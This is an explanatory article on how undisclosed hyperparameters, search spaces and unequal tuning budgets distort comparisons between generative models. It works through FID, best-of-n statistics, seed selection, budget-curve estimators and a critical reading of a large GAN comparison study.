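# Undisclosed Hyperparameter and Architecture Choices in Machine-Learning Papers and Their Effect on Comparisons Between Generative Models

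## What a generative-model paper chooses and what it reports

A generative model is a machine-learning model that learns from examples and produces new samples resembling them, such as photographs of faces or rows of a patient database. Researchers who propose a new one normally compare it with existing methods, called baselines, and print a table of scores in which the new method does better. Each score depends on the method, but also on the network the researchers built, the loss they minimised, the values they chose for many other settings, and how hard they searched for good values. Researchers often leave some of this out of the paper. A reader then cannot tell whether the new idea or a luckier setting produced the gap. Under other settings the two methods might swap places, which is called a rank reversal.

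### The main families of generative models

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal that all these models share, which is to approximate the unknown probability distribution of the training data well enough to generate realistic new samples. The families differ in how they do this.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns random numbers into samples. The discriminator receives real and generated samples and estimates how likely each is to be real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to improve its estimates and updating the generator so that the discriminator rates its samples as real. Training may never converge. Lai and colleagues call it notoriously unstable and say it often depends on careful architecture design and engineering.

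A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which maps each example to a probability distribution over a set of hidden numbers (the latent variables), and a decoder, which rebuilds the example from those variables. Its loss combines a penalty for poor reconstruction with a penalty for latent distributions that differ from a simple fixed distribution, the prior, which is often Gaussian. To generate a new example, one draws latent variables from the prior and runs only the decoder.

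Diffusion models use a fixed procedure that gradually adds noise to an example until only noise remains. A network learns to remove the noise at every noise level, and generation starts from pure noise and produces a clean sample in many small steps. Flow models instead learn a velocity, the direction in which a partly noisy sample should move at each moment to become data. The two are closely related, since sampling from either amounts to solving a differential equation.

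### The choices behind a score

The architecture is the network's layer types, depth, width and connections. The loss function turns the network's errors into the single number that training reduces, and loss weights multiply the function's separate terms. Optimiser settings control the training run and include the learning rate (the size of each update) and the number of updates. Sampling settings apply only after training. In a diffusion model they include the number of steps and the guidance scale, which pushes outputs toward a requested class or prompt but reduces their variety. A researcher can change both without retraining the model.

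A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher fixes rather than one learned in training. A configuration is a complete set of choices for the architecture, loss, loss weights and other hyperparameters.

Loss weights are the least intuitive item here, and the VAE shows best what they do. *Dynamic β-VAEs for quantifying biodiversity by clustering optically recorded insect signals* (2021) gives the loss in its simplest form:

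L = L_rec + β × L_reg

L_rec is the reconstruction error, L_reg is the regulariser (the penalty for straying from the prior), and β is the loss weight. At β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) explains that a β above 1 encourages latent variables that each capture a separate feature of the data, but worsens reconstruction. *ControlVAE* (2020) reports that researchers who lowered the weight obtained sharper outputs, but the latent distribution was far from the prior. During generation, the decoder then receives samples from the prior that are unlike anything it received in training.

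Even when a paper reports β, the loss may remain undetermined. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If one programmer sums the squared errors over those values and another averages them, the second programmer's reconstruction term is 3,072 times smaller, so the same β = 1 gives the regulariser 3,072 times as much relative influence.

In diffusion and flow models, the loss weights apply to noise levels. Let t run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a clean image). The network may predict the clean image, the noise or the velocity, and each target has its own implied weighting. *Training Flow Matching* (2026) derives that a plain squared error on the velocity equals a squared error on the clean image multiplied by 1/(1 − t)². This factor is 4 at t = 0.5 and 100 at t = 0.9, so the velocity loss puts far more emphasis on nearly clean images. A network with unlimited flexibility would reach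 the same solution under every weighting, but real networks have limited flexibility, and in practice the trained models differ. Training may also sample some noise levels more often than others. The effective weight is the written weight times the sampling frequency, so a reader needs both to calculate it.

### FID and C2ST

The usual score for generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. They passed the real training images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, an existing image classifier, and recorded the values in one of its late layers. These values describe what an image shows better than raw pixels do. The calculation treats each set of values as a Gaussian cloud, with mean m and covariance C for the generated images and m′ and C′ for the real ones:

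FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds. The second measures how much the clouds differ in spread and orientation. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical clouds give 0, and lower is better.

FID has known weaknesses. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) measured the FID between two sets of real images, which should be 0. With samples of 10,000, the average was 5.19 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and 1.25 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. These figures hardly varied between repetitions, so the error is a bias and not noise, and two FIDs are comparable only if both teams used the same number of images. Lucic and colleagues also point out that a model that only stored its training images would get a perfect score.

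For table rows and other data without a suitable image classifier, researchers often use the classifier two-sample test (C2ST), which *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out. They label real examples 0 and generated ones 1, shuffle them, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the generator has matched the data, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy stays near 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.016 for 1,000 held-out examples. The result also depends on the classifier, since a simple one misses differences that a flexible one would find. *Under the Hood of Tabular Data Generation Models* (Kindji, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues, 2024) uses XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees, and reports the area under its ROC curve instead of its accuracy. That area is the probability that the classifier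 scores a random synthetic row as more likely to be synthetic than a random real one. A value of 0.5 is ideal, and 1.0 means that the classifier separates real from synthetic every time.

Both scores are computed from samples from one trained configuration, so they measure that configuration rather than the method in general. Heusel and colleagues, for example, proposed giving the discriminator and the generator of a GAN separate learning rates. On CIFAR-10, this improved the best FID from 37.7 to 36.9 for DCGAN and from 29.3 to 24.8 for WGAN-GP, although for WGAN-GP they also changed how often the discriminator was updated. The gain was 0.8 points with one GAN and 4.5 with the other, and switching between the GANs changed the score by more than either. The team also chose learning rates for each experiment and decided when to stop training by watching the scores. The FID of 36.9 therefore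 depends on the choice of GAN, the specific learning rates and the stopping point, as well as on the use of separate rates.

### Four levels of disclosure

Authors can disclose the path to a score in more or less depth. The table uses an imaginary VAE as its example.

| What the authors disclose | Example | What a reader gains |
|---|---|---|
| The final values | β = 0.5, learning rate 0.0002, four layers, 200,000 updates | Enough to attempt the same training run |
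| The search space | β from 0.1 to 10, learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.01, two to eight layers | Knowledge of which alternatives the authors allowed |
| The tuning budget and selection rule | 50 random configurations, one run each, lowest FID on validation data wins | A measure of the effort behind the winner |
| The spread of scores | Median and range of FID over the 50 configurations, and over five seeds of the winner | A sense of how typical the reported score is |

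The search space is the set of configurations that tuning may try. The tuning budget is the number of configurations tried, or the compute spent on them, before the authors pick one to report. *Show Your Work* (Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) treats both as necessary for comparing two methods, because the number of trials can by itself decide which method looks better. Readers cannot infer that number from the final values alone, since an FID of 8 could come from the third trial or the three-hundredth.

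Papers need to state their selection rule because researchers tune for different things. Kindji and colleagues chose configurations by C2ST. They note that an earlier study tuned its generators so that a predictor trained on the synthetic rows would do well, and that another weighted realism, usefulness and privacy equally. A generator tuned for privacy will probably score poorly on C2ST, even if it protects privacy well. The search method also matters. Card and colleagues rank manual search, in which a researcher adjusts settings by experience after each run, as the least reproducible because different people make different decisions.

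Changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, can also shift a method's score. Lucic and colleagues list several defensible ways to summarize the resulting spread: the best score for a claim about peak performance, the mean or median for a method that does well in expectation, and the worst for robustness. Comparing one method's best score with another's average is misleading, and a reader who sees a single number per method can't tell when this has happened.

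### How disclosure fails

In the simplest case, the value appears nowhere. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), a report on the NeurIPS reproducibility programme, lists incomplete specification of the model or training procedure among the reasons others cannot repeat a result. Released code does not always fill the gap. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) observes that some authors publish a trained model and the code to run it but no training code, which makes it hardly possible to know how they trained it. Public code can also omit extra test-time processing that contributed to the reported scores.

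In other cases, the value appears only in the code. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe it as common for page limits to push details out of the paper. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), a collection of mismatches between papers and their code, uses the term "paper omission" for a critical component that is in the code but not in the text. This is the mildest failure for someone willing to read the repository, but someone who has only the paper still lacks the value. Even with the repository, a reader may be unsure which settings were used if it holds several settings files and no record of which one produced which score.

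A paper can also contradict its code, which is worse than omitting a detail because the reader has no reason to check. In one example from *SciCoQA*, a layer multiplies a network's internal values by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The paper's formula puts no limits on the scale or the shift. The code first restricts both to the range from 0 to 1, so the layer can shrink values but never enlarge them, and can only shift them upward. Anyone who builds the model from the formula gets a different architecture. Baumgärtner and Gurevych do not count a mismatched default value as a discrepancy if the code can still run with the paper's settings. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves readers unsure which value produced a published score.

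In the last failure, the paper fully documents the new method but not how the baselines were tuned. The authors may have tried hundreds of configurations of their own method and run each baseline only at its published default settings, which may have been chosen for a different data set. Kindji and colleagues found that most existing benchmarks of tabular generators report only default hyperparameters. Using defaults takes little compute and may do no harm if every method gets the same treatment, but a default that suited one data set can be a poor choice for another. Readers can't detect unequal treatment from the new method's code, because that code doesn't show how the baselines were tuned.

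### Reproducing a number and comparing two methods

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, define reproduction as running an experiment again, independently, from the authors' released materials and getting numerically compatible measurements. They write the outcome of an attempt as

Y = μ + D + ε

where μ is the average score of the experiment as specified, D is the shift from any departure from that specification, and ε is the variation between runs. More runs average out ε but leave D untouched. A wrong loss weight therefore stays wrong over any number of seeds. Under this definition a score well above the published one is as much a failure as a score well below it, since the aim is agreement.

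Reproducing a paper's reported number does little to confirm its ranking of methods. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues covers only measurements of each paper's own method, not the baselines. That makes sense for testing reproduction, but a paper could pass every task without anyone checking the comparison in its main table. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) distinguishes methodological reproducibility, which verifies a result, from inferential reproducibility, which verifies a conclusion. Card and colleagues adopt an inferential standard, under which two groups with different implementations should reach the same conclusion about which method performs better.

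Reproducible scores can still support a wrong comparison. Suppose method A reaches an FID of 8.0 after a search over 200 configurations, while method B reaches 9.5 at its default setting. With everything released, an outside team reproduces both scores to the decimal. Someone then tries 200 configurations of B as well and gets 7.6, so the claim that A beats B was wrong at that budget. Conversely, if a second team computes FID from fewer images, both scores may rise by a point or so and fail to reproduce, but their order may stay the same.

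This problem arises in practice. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers often revise conclusions about the best algorithm or architecture when the experimental settings change. Even if A won a fair comparison, the result would not identify the cause, because new methods tend to change the network, loss weights and optimiser settings all at once. Pineau and colleagues stress how hard it is to establish that the component credited with raising the score actually did so.

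## How the number of configurations tried decides which method looks better

When researchers tune a method by FID and report the best result, they publish the lowest of n scores, which tends to be lower when n is larger. The size of this effect can be calculated with elementary probability if the distribution of the method's scores over its search space is known.

### The expected best of n trials

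Suppose a researcher draws configurations at random from a search space, each independently of the others. This is random search, and it makes every trial's score a draw from one fixed distribution. Let F(y) be the probability that a single trial scores y or lower. The best of n trials is above y only if all n trials are, so the probability that the best is y or lower is

F_n(y) = 1 − (1 − F(y))^n

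The simplest case has scores spread evenly between a best value a and a worst value b. One trial then scores above y with probability (b − y)/(b − a), and all n do so with that probability raised to the power n. The average of a quantity that never falls below a equals a plus the integral, from a upwards, of its probability of exceeding y. This gives

E[best of n] = a + ∫ₐᵇ ((b − y)/(b − a))^n dy = a + (b − a)/(n + 1)

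With one trial, the expected score is the midpoint of the range. With nine trials, it is a tenth of the range above the best possible value. Early trials help most. Going from one trial to four lowers the expected score by 30% of the range, while going from 50 to 100 lowers it by only 1%.

### Two methods that change places

Suppose the FIDs of method A's configurations are spread evenly from 20 to 60, and those of method B's from 25 to 45. A's best configuration is better than B's, but B is easier to tune because its poor configurations are not as bad.

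| Trials per method | Expected best FID of A | Expected best FID of B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 35 | B by 5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | Tie |
| 9 | 24 | 27 | A by 3 |
| 19 | 22 | 26 | A by 4 |

A team that tries one configuration of each method will probably report that B wins, but if it tries 19 of each, it will probably report that A wins. Both results can be correct for the number of configurations tried. Individual comparisons also vary, and with nine configurations of each method, B still comes out ahead about 19% of the time.

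Method A's expected best FID is 22 after 19 trials and 40 after one. An author who gave the 19-trial version a new name and used the one-trial version as a baseline would report a gain of 18 points on average, although the methods are identical. The size of that gain depends on the assumption that scores are evenly spread. But whatever the distribution, each of 20 independent trials of one method is equally likely to have the lowest FID if ties are negligible, so the side with 19 trials wins 95% of the time. More generally, n trials of a method beat m trials of the same method with probability n/(n + m). A baseline's default setting may be little better than a single random draw on a new data set.

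A comparison between methods with different tuning budgets can still be informative if the method with the smaller budget wins. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Show Your Work* that giving that method more trials would not reverse the conclusion. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the method, the budget or both.

Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and a convolutional neural network on classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy with budgets below about ten trials, and the network had higher expected accuracy with larger budgets. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compares algorithms that learn to control robots and play games from recorded data, using up to about 200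 trials per algorithm and data set. In tasks with continuous controls, most of the improvement in scores came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of algorithms took longer to settle. Scores that have stopped improving are therefore weak evidence that the ranking is final. With discrete controls, as in Atari games, the ranking settled early while scores kept improving.

The budget at which two methods cross also depends on the shape of their score distributions. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, derive the shape to expect among good configurations. Near the best setting, the average score rises roughly as a quadratic function of the distance from it, which leads to

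F(y) = ((y − α)/(β − α))^(γ/2)

Here α is the best possible score, β sets the width of the distribution, and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, or the number of independent directions in the search space that affect the score. The evenly spread scores above correspond to γ = 2. When γ is larger, good configurations are rarer and the distance to α shrinks more slowly as n grows, roughly in proportion to n^(−2/γ).

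Suppose A keeps its range of 20 to 60 but has γ = 4. Its expected best of nine trials is then 31.4 instead of 24, which is worse than B's 27, and A does not overtake B until both have had 42 trials. A paper that gave each method 20 trials would seem thorough but would, on average, favour B, which has the worse optimum.

Lourie and colleagues tested their formula, with seed noise added, on 1,024 random configurations each of a small language model, a fine-tuned text classifier and an image classifier. The formula closely fitted the best 34% to 57% of the scores. None of these models was an image generator, so applying the formula to FID is an extrapolation.

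### Selecting on noise alone

In the examples so far, the winning configuration really is better than the others, but selection also improves the reported score when all the configurations are equally good. Suppose ten runs differ only in their seeds, and their FIDs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of ten independent normal draws averages 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the reported FID will average about 3.1 points below the configuration's mean. The gap is 2.3 points for the best of five runs and 5.0 for the best of 100.

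The real noise can be smaller. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 copies of SiT-B/2, a flow-matching image generator, using the same recipe but different seeds, and scored each copy on ten fresh sets of generated images. The average FID was 34.74. The standard deviation was 0.44 between trained networks, or 1.3% of the average, and 0.14 between image sets from the same network. If FID were normally distributed across networks, the best of 25 would average about 0.86 below the mean. The best network scored 33.75, which is 0.99 below the mean.

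Dufour and colleagues recommend treating FID gaps under about 1.3% as inconclusive. That margin is too small if an author has picked the best seed, because the best of ten would average 1.9% below the mean FID and could be mistaken for an improvement. Generating new images from the selected network would not reveal the problem, since most of the random variation comes from training. Someone would have to train the configuration again with new seeds.

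Scores in a hyperparameter search vary with both the configuration and the random seed. Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of 731 algorithm and data set pairs. Among the best quarter of configurations, however, the two sources of variation were about equal. Once the bad configurations are discarded, the choice among the rest therefore depends partly on which runs had lucky seeds.

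Selection can even make independent teams agree more closely on a wrong value. In *The Random Analyst*, Biau (2026) considers 2,981 independent estimates of a quantity whose true value is 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.100. A study that reports the largest estimate gets 0.354 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.033 across repetitions of the whole study with new data. Two such studies would therefore report similar values, but the chance that they selected the same estimate is only 1 in 2,981. The same applies to FID on a smaller scale. If two teams each report the best of ten seeds, and single runs have a standard deviation of 2, the reported scores have a standard deviation of only about 1.2 and are on average 3.1 points too low.

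The same selection can happen in public rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies that privately tested several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, and published only the best one. In its simulations of up to 50 variants, the expected best score rose with the number tested.

### Estimating the budget curve from finished trials

The budget curve plots the expected best score against the number of trials, so it shows how much tuning contributed to a result. Dodge and colleagues showed how to estimate it from the trials a researcher has already run, without any further training. They wrote their estimator for scores where higher is better. For FID, sort the N finished scores from lowest, y₁, to highest, y_N. The estimated best of n is

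Ê(n) = Σᵢ yᵢ × [((N − i + 1)/N)^n − ((N − i)/N)^n]

The bracket is the probability that yᵢ is the lowest of n scores drawn at random with replacement from the N. If three runs scored 20, 30 and 60, and n = 2, the lowest of the two draws is 20 with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, 30 with probability (2/3)² − (1/3)² = 3/9, and 60 with probability (1/3)² = 1/9. The estimate is (5 × 20 + 3 × 30 + 1 × 60)/9 = 27.8. At n = 1, the estimate is the plain average, 36.7.

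The curve can also give a rough estimate of undisclosed tuning effort. Dodge and colleagues tuned BiDAF, a question-answering model whose original paper did not report how much tuning it involved. Random search needed about 55 trials, or 18 days on a graphics processor, before its expected best score matched the published one. This figure estimates the effort an outsider would need, since the original team may have needed less by relying on experience.

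*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the estimator, on average, makes methods look worse than they are. In the example, it gives 24.1 at n = 3, although the best of the three runs scored 20, because repeated draws can miss that run. The paper's unbiased alternative draws runs without repetition. For n = 2, the three possible pairs have minima of 20, 20 and 30, so the estimate is 23.3.

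Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) defended their original estimator in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. In simulations, it had the lowest mean squared error, because the unbiased version varied more from sample to sample. They also took 100 real trials of each of two text classifiers and repeatedly drew smaller samples of 15 to 30 trials. The unbiased estimator picked the wrong classifier more often than the original did. The original seems the better default for comparing methods, at least at these sample sizes.

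Sampling error matters more than the choice between the two estimators. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) compared two text classifiers using 25 trials of each. In one sample, the more complex classifier overtook the simpler one after 13 or 20 trials, depending on the estimator. In a second sample of 25, it never did. Researchers usually express this uncertainty with the bootstrap, which resamples the observed trials many times. It works badly here because no resample can contain a score better than the best one observed. Tang and colleagues found that nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20. They note that the intervals Lucic and colleagues computed for GANs have the same problem.

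Lourie, Cho and He instead derive bands that contain the entire median curve with exactly the stated probability, provided that the trials are independent and the scores continuous. Bounding the curve over the first k trials at 80% confidence takes about 6.25 × k trials, so a claim about the best of ten needs more than 60. The 2025 formula for the shape of the distribution reduces the number of trials needed, but it adds an assumption about that shape. With 48 trials, the earlier bands stopped being informative after a budget of eight, while bands based on the formula extended beyond 48.

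### Opposite conclusions from different search spaces

Equal numbers of trials don't make a comparison fair if the search spaces differ. In the FID example, B leads at one trial, with an expected score of 35 against A's 40. If researchers use their experience with A to exclude the worse half of its configurations, its scores run from 20 to 40 and its expected score at one trial falls to 30. A then leads, even though the methods and the number of trials are the same.

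*Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the choice of which settings to tune can change a comparison between optimisers, the algorithms that update a network's weights. The paper compared optimisers by training VGG16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Following an earlier study, it first tuned only the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) beat Adam. When it also tuned ε, a constant in Adam's update rule, the difference essentially vanished. With a very large ε, Adam's updates are almost the same as those of SGD with momentum, so the wider search included near-copies of Adam's competitors.

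The error bars in the first experiment supported SGD's lead. But significance tests measure variation among runs within the chosen search space, so they cannot show what a different space would have produced. Cooper and colleagues therefore formalize the problem in logic, imagining a demon with a limited computing budget that may choose any permitted search settings and seeds, and may discard results before showing them to a researcher. A procedure for drawing conclusions is safe if the demon cannot lead the researcher to conclude that A beats B with one set of choices and that it does not with another. The demon represents the worst case, but an honest researcher can make the same misleading choices by accident.

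Their proposed defence is to demand agreement. A researcher runs K × R random trials, splits them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is safe if

R ≥ √(t × e^(γK)/K)

In this formula, γ limits how much the permitted search distributions may differ, so that no configuration is more than e^γ times as likely under one as under another. This γ is unrelated to the one used by Lourie and colleagues. The required R grows only with the square root of the demon's budget, so an honest researcher can defend against someone with far more computing power.

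The required R grows much faster with K, the number of trials per group. If one permitted distribution can make a configuration at most twice as likely as another does, R must be at least about 10√t for groups of 10 trials and 229√t for groups of 20. This condition also excludes the change that caused the reversal, the switch between fixing ε at its default and searching over a continuous range. Fixing ε puts all the probability on one value, and the continuous search gives that value essentially none, so no finite γ covers both. Researchers still have to agree beforehand on which search spaces are reasonable.

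In practice, Cooper and colleagues used a looser version, with 200 trials per optimiser and repeated majority votes among random subsets. In about 79% of the votes, SGD did not beat Adam, which was enough for a conclusion at a 75% threshold but not at 80%. They recommend that researchers state how they chose the search space and widen it until performance starts to worsen at the edges. The procedure guards against contradictory conclusions but does not guarantee a true one, because a method could lose consistently if every permitted space omits its best settings.

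Even a wide, published search space does not make a comparison fully fair. Dodge and colleagues (2019) observe that researchers know better hyperparameter ranges for familiar methods, and that the past experiments behind this knowledge are hard to count. Trials also differ in running time. In their sentiment experiment, a neural network trial took 39 seconds on a GPU and a logistic regression trial took 1.56 seconds on a CPU, so ten neural network trials took as long as 250 logistic regression trials.

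### Sequential and manual tuning

The formulas for the best of n assume independent trials, but Bayesian optimisation, a common automated method, uses earlier results to choose the next configuration, and a researcher tuning by hand does the same informally. Suppose the three runs in the earlier example came in the order 60, 30, 20, each an adjustment of the one before. The estimator gives 27.8 for a budget of two, but this researcher's best after two trials was 30, and the run that scored 20 might never have happened without the first two. Estimating a budget curve for a sequential search requires repeating the entire search several times. Lourie, Cho and He suggest random search for comparing methods, even if researchers use something faster to find the settings they deploy. They add that random search becomes ineffective when too many hyperparameters matter.

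Trials can also be dependent because the configurations resemble each other. Ten learning rates within 1% of one another are far from ten independent trials. Biau shows that the gain from selecting on noise depends on how distinguishable the candidates are, not on their nominal number. If the noise in every pair of ten scores has a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain halves, from 3.1 points to 1.5 in the example with a standard deviation of 2. The reported number of trials can therefore overstate how much searching was done, but it can also understate it when a researcher starts with good settings from an earlier project.

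Manual tuning adds another problem because the researcher decides when to stop. Suppose someone tunes A until its FID falls below 27, which is B's expected best after nine trials. Each random trial of A has a 7/40 chance of scoring below 27, so A is certain to get there eventually and takes fewer than six trials on average. Its final FID averages 23.5. A paper that reports "six trials" would be accurate but would omit that the researcher stopped because A had reached the target.

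*How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) argues that automated methods replace the problem of finding good settings with that of finding a good search space, which still depends on expert intuition. When computing power is limited, Bayesian optimisation depends strongly on the choice of search space.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

If a researcher uses the same data to select a configuration and to report its score, the score partly reflects the luck that helped the configuration get selected. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes how more tuning can also make the final model worse, by replacing a good configuration with one that scores better on the validation data but performs worse on new data.

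Separate test data removes this bias, but repeatedly checking the test score and adjusting the method in response can undo the benefit. Biau proves that, when every candidate on its own would converge to the true value, evaluating the selected one on fresh data restores convergence to that value. For generative models, a fresh set of reference images corrects for a configuration that happened to suit the first set. It does not correct for a lucky seed, since the selected network stays the same, or for unequal tuning budgets.

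## Searches that give every GAN the same tuning budget

By 2018, researchers had proposed many GAN variants without agreeing on which worked best, partly because few comparisons gave every variant the same hyperparameter tuning budget. In a NeurIPS paper that year, Lucic and colleagues trained seven GANs and a VAE, trying the same number of random hyperparameter configurations for each.

### Seven losses on one network

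The seven GANs differ mainly in their losses. The minimax GAN trains the generator to lower the discriminator's success at spotting fakes. The non-saturating GAN, from the same paper, trains the generator to raise the probability that the discriminator assigns to generated images being real, which gives the generator a stronger training signal. LSGAN replaces the logarithms in these losses with squared errors.

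WGAN's discriminator can output any number instead of a probability, and the model is trained to reduce the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In theory, this requires a discriminator whose output never changes too steeply, so WGAN clips the discriminator's weights to small values. WGAN-GP instead adds a gradient penalty, a loss term that pushes the steepness towards 1. DRAGAN applies a similar penalty near the real images. BEGAN uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, as its discriminator and compares its errors on real and generated images.

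All seven GANs used the generator and discriminator of InfoGAN, an earlier model, except that BEGAN needed its autoencoder, which the team built with a similar number of parameters. None of the seven was designed for this network. The data sets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces).

Lucic and colleagues drew 100 configurations for each model and data set, 3,200 in all, from wide ranges listed in their March 2018 preprint. The learning rate ran from 0.00001 to 0.01, and β₁, a momentum setting of the Adam optimiser, from 0 to 1. The discriminator got one or five updates per generator update and was trained with or without batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values across a batch of images. WGAN-GP and DRAGAN also had a penalty weight from 0.1 to 100, WGAN had a clipping value, and BEGAN had two extra settings.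 The 100 trials therefore had to cover four hyperparameters for the non-saturating GAN but six for BEGAN. Lucic and colleagues acknowledge that this favours simpler models but consider it fair because practitioners face the same difficulty.

A second search drew 50 configurations from narrower ranges, which the team chose using the results of the wide search on Fashion-MNIST. This simulates a practitioner who applies experience from one data set to the next. The team then retrained each winning configuration with 50 seeds. Reproducing the experiments would take about 6.85 years on one Nvidia P100 graphics processor.

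### An order that changes with the data set

The table gives each winner's mean FID and standard deviation over seeds, after the team removed outlying runs. The rows run from best to worst on CelebA. The published paper and the preprint contain identical figures.

| Model | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 30.0 ± 1.0 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 20.3 ± 5.0 |
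| BEGAN | 38.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
| WGAN | 41.3 ± 2.0 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 6.7 ± 0.4 |
| DRAGAN | 42.3 ± 3.0 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 7.6 ± 0.4 |
| LSGAN | 53.9 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 7.8 ± 0.6 |
| Non-saturating GAN | 55.0 ± 3.3 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 6.8 ± 0.5 |
| Minimax GAN | 65.6 ± 4.2 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 9.8 ± 0.9 |
| VAE | 85.7 ± 3.8 | 155.7 ± 11.6 | 58.7 ± 1.2 | 23.8 ± 0.6 |

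WGAN-GP is the worst of the GANs on MNIST, at 20.3 against 6.8 for the non-saturating GAN, but the best on CelebA, at 30.0 against 55.0. Both gaps are several times the variation between seeds. Two honest, well-tuned comparisons of these methods could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one used only digits and the other only faces.

The ranking also changed with the metric. Lucic and colleagues built a data set of grey triangles for which they could estimate precision (the share of generated images that are close to valid triangles) and recall (the share of real triangles the generator can reproduce). The non-saturating GAN and WGAN did well on both. Their preprint reports that WGAN-GP, which ranked first on CelebA, failed to reach high recall.

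### A worse model with a larger budget

To plot the effect of the tuning budget, Lucic and colleagues repeatedly drew k of each model's 100 finished runs at random and recorded the lowest FID in each draw. The average of these lowest FIDs falls as k grows, as the formula for the expected best of k trials predicts. Over a useful range of FIDs, a "bad" model with a large budget beat a "good" model with a small one.

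The team found that no statistically significant comparison was possible with small budgets. In the preprint, all the models reached a similar lowest FID when the budget was below about 15 configurations. The team concluded that reporting only the lowest FID is meaningless and that papers should give the distribution of the lowest FID at a fixed budget.

The search also tested the hyperparameters that each method's authors had recommended. In the plots of all 100 runs, these settings were often so far from the best that Lucic and colleagues judged tuning necessary. Narrow ranges chosen on Fashion-MNIST carried over well to other data sets for the non-saturating GAN but less well for WGAN. Default settings can therefore disadvantage some baselines more than others.

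### Whether the GANs really came out equal

The study's own table only partly supports the abstract's claim that most models "can reach similar scores with enough hyperparameter optimization and random restarts". After 100 trials each, the GANs' scores on CelebA still range from 30.0 to 65.6, a factor of more than two. Contrary to the paper's conclusion, differences between algorithms also seem to matter more on CelebA as the budget grows, since the models were hard to tell apart at small budgets and clearly different at the largest one.

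The paper also claims that no tested algorithm consistently outperforms the non-saturating GAN, but WGAN has a lower mean FID on all four data sets. The difference of 0.1 on MNIST is negligible, but the differences of 5.0, 3.3 and 13.7 on the others are much larger than the uncertainty in means over 50 seeds. Those seeds don't measure the variation due to the search itself, because a second draw of 100 configurations might have found a better setting for either model. WGAN is also more sensitive to the choice of search ranges, which is a disadvantage in practice. The evidence supports the claim that no GAN is best on every data set, which is weaker than the claim that the GANs are equal.

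Lucic and colleagues put the point more strongly in their preprint, writing that they found no evidence across all data sets for claims of superiority over the original GAN. They also wrote that the non-saturating GAN had the best FID on MNIST, although their table gave 6.8 for it and 6.7 for WGAN. They dropped that passage from the published version and added a section on limitations.

One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Lucic and colleagues called its conclusions too strong, because similar average performance across data sets does not mean that every GAN reaches the same best score on each. Another noticed that WGAN or WGAN-GP had the lowest FID on every data set and that the paper's discussion of results did not mention this. A third found the main conclusion unsurprising and of little help to practitioners, and pointed out that few researchers had the computing power to replicate the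 work.

The most serious objection was to the use of one network architecture for every loss. This keeps a better network from being mistaken for a better loss, but a loss may need a particular kind of network to do well. One reviewer suggested claiming only that the losses do not differ significantly for this architecture. The published paper acknowledges that larger networks, which harder data sets might require, could produce larger differences between methods. The study also gave the generator and discriminator the same learning rate in every trial, so it did not test the separate rates that had improved FID for Heusel and colleagues.

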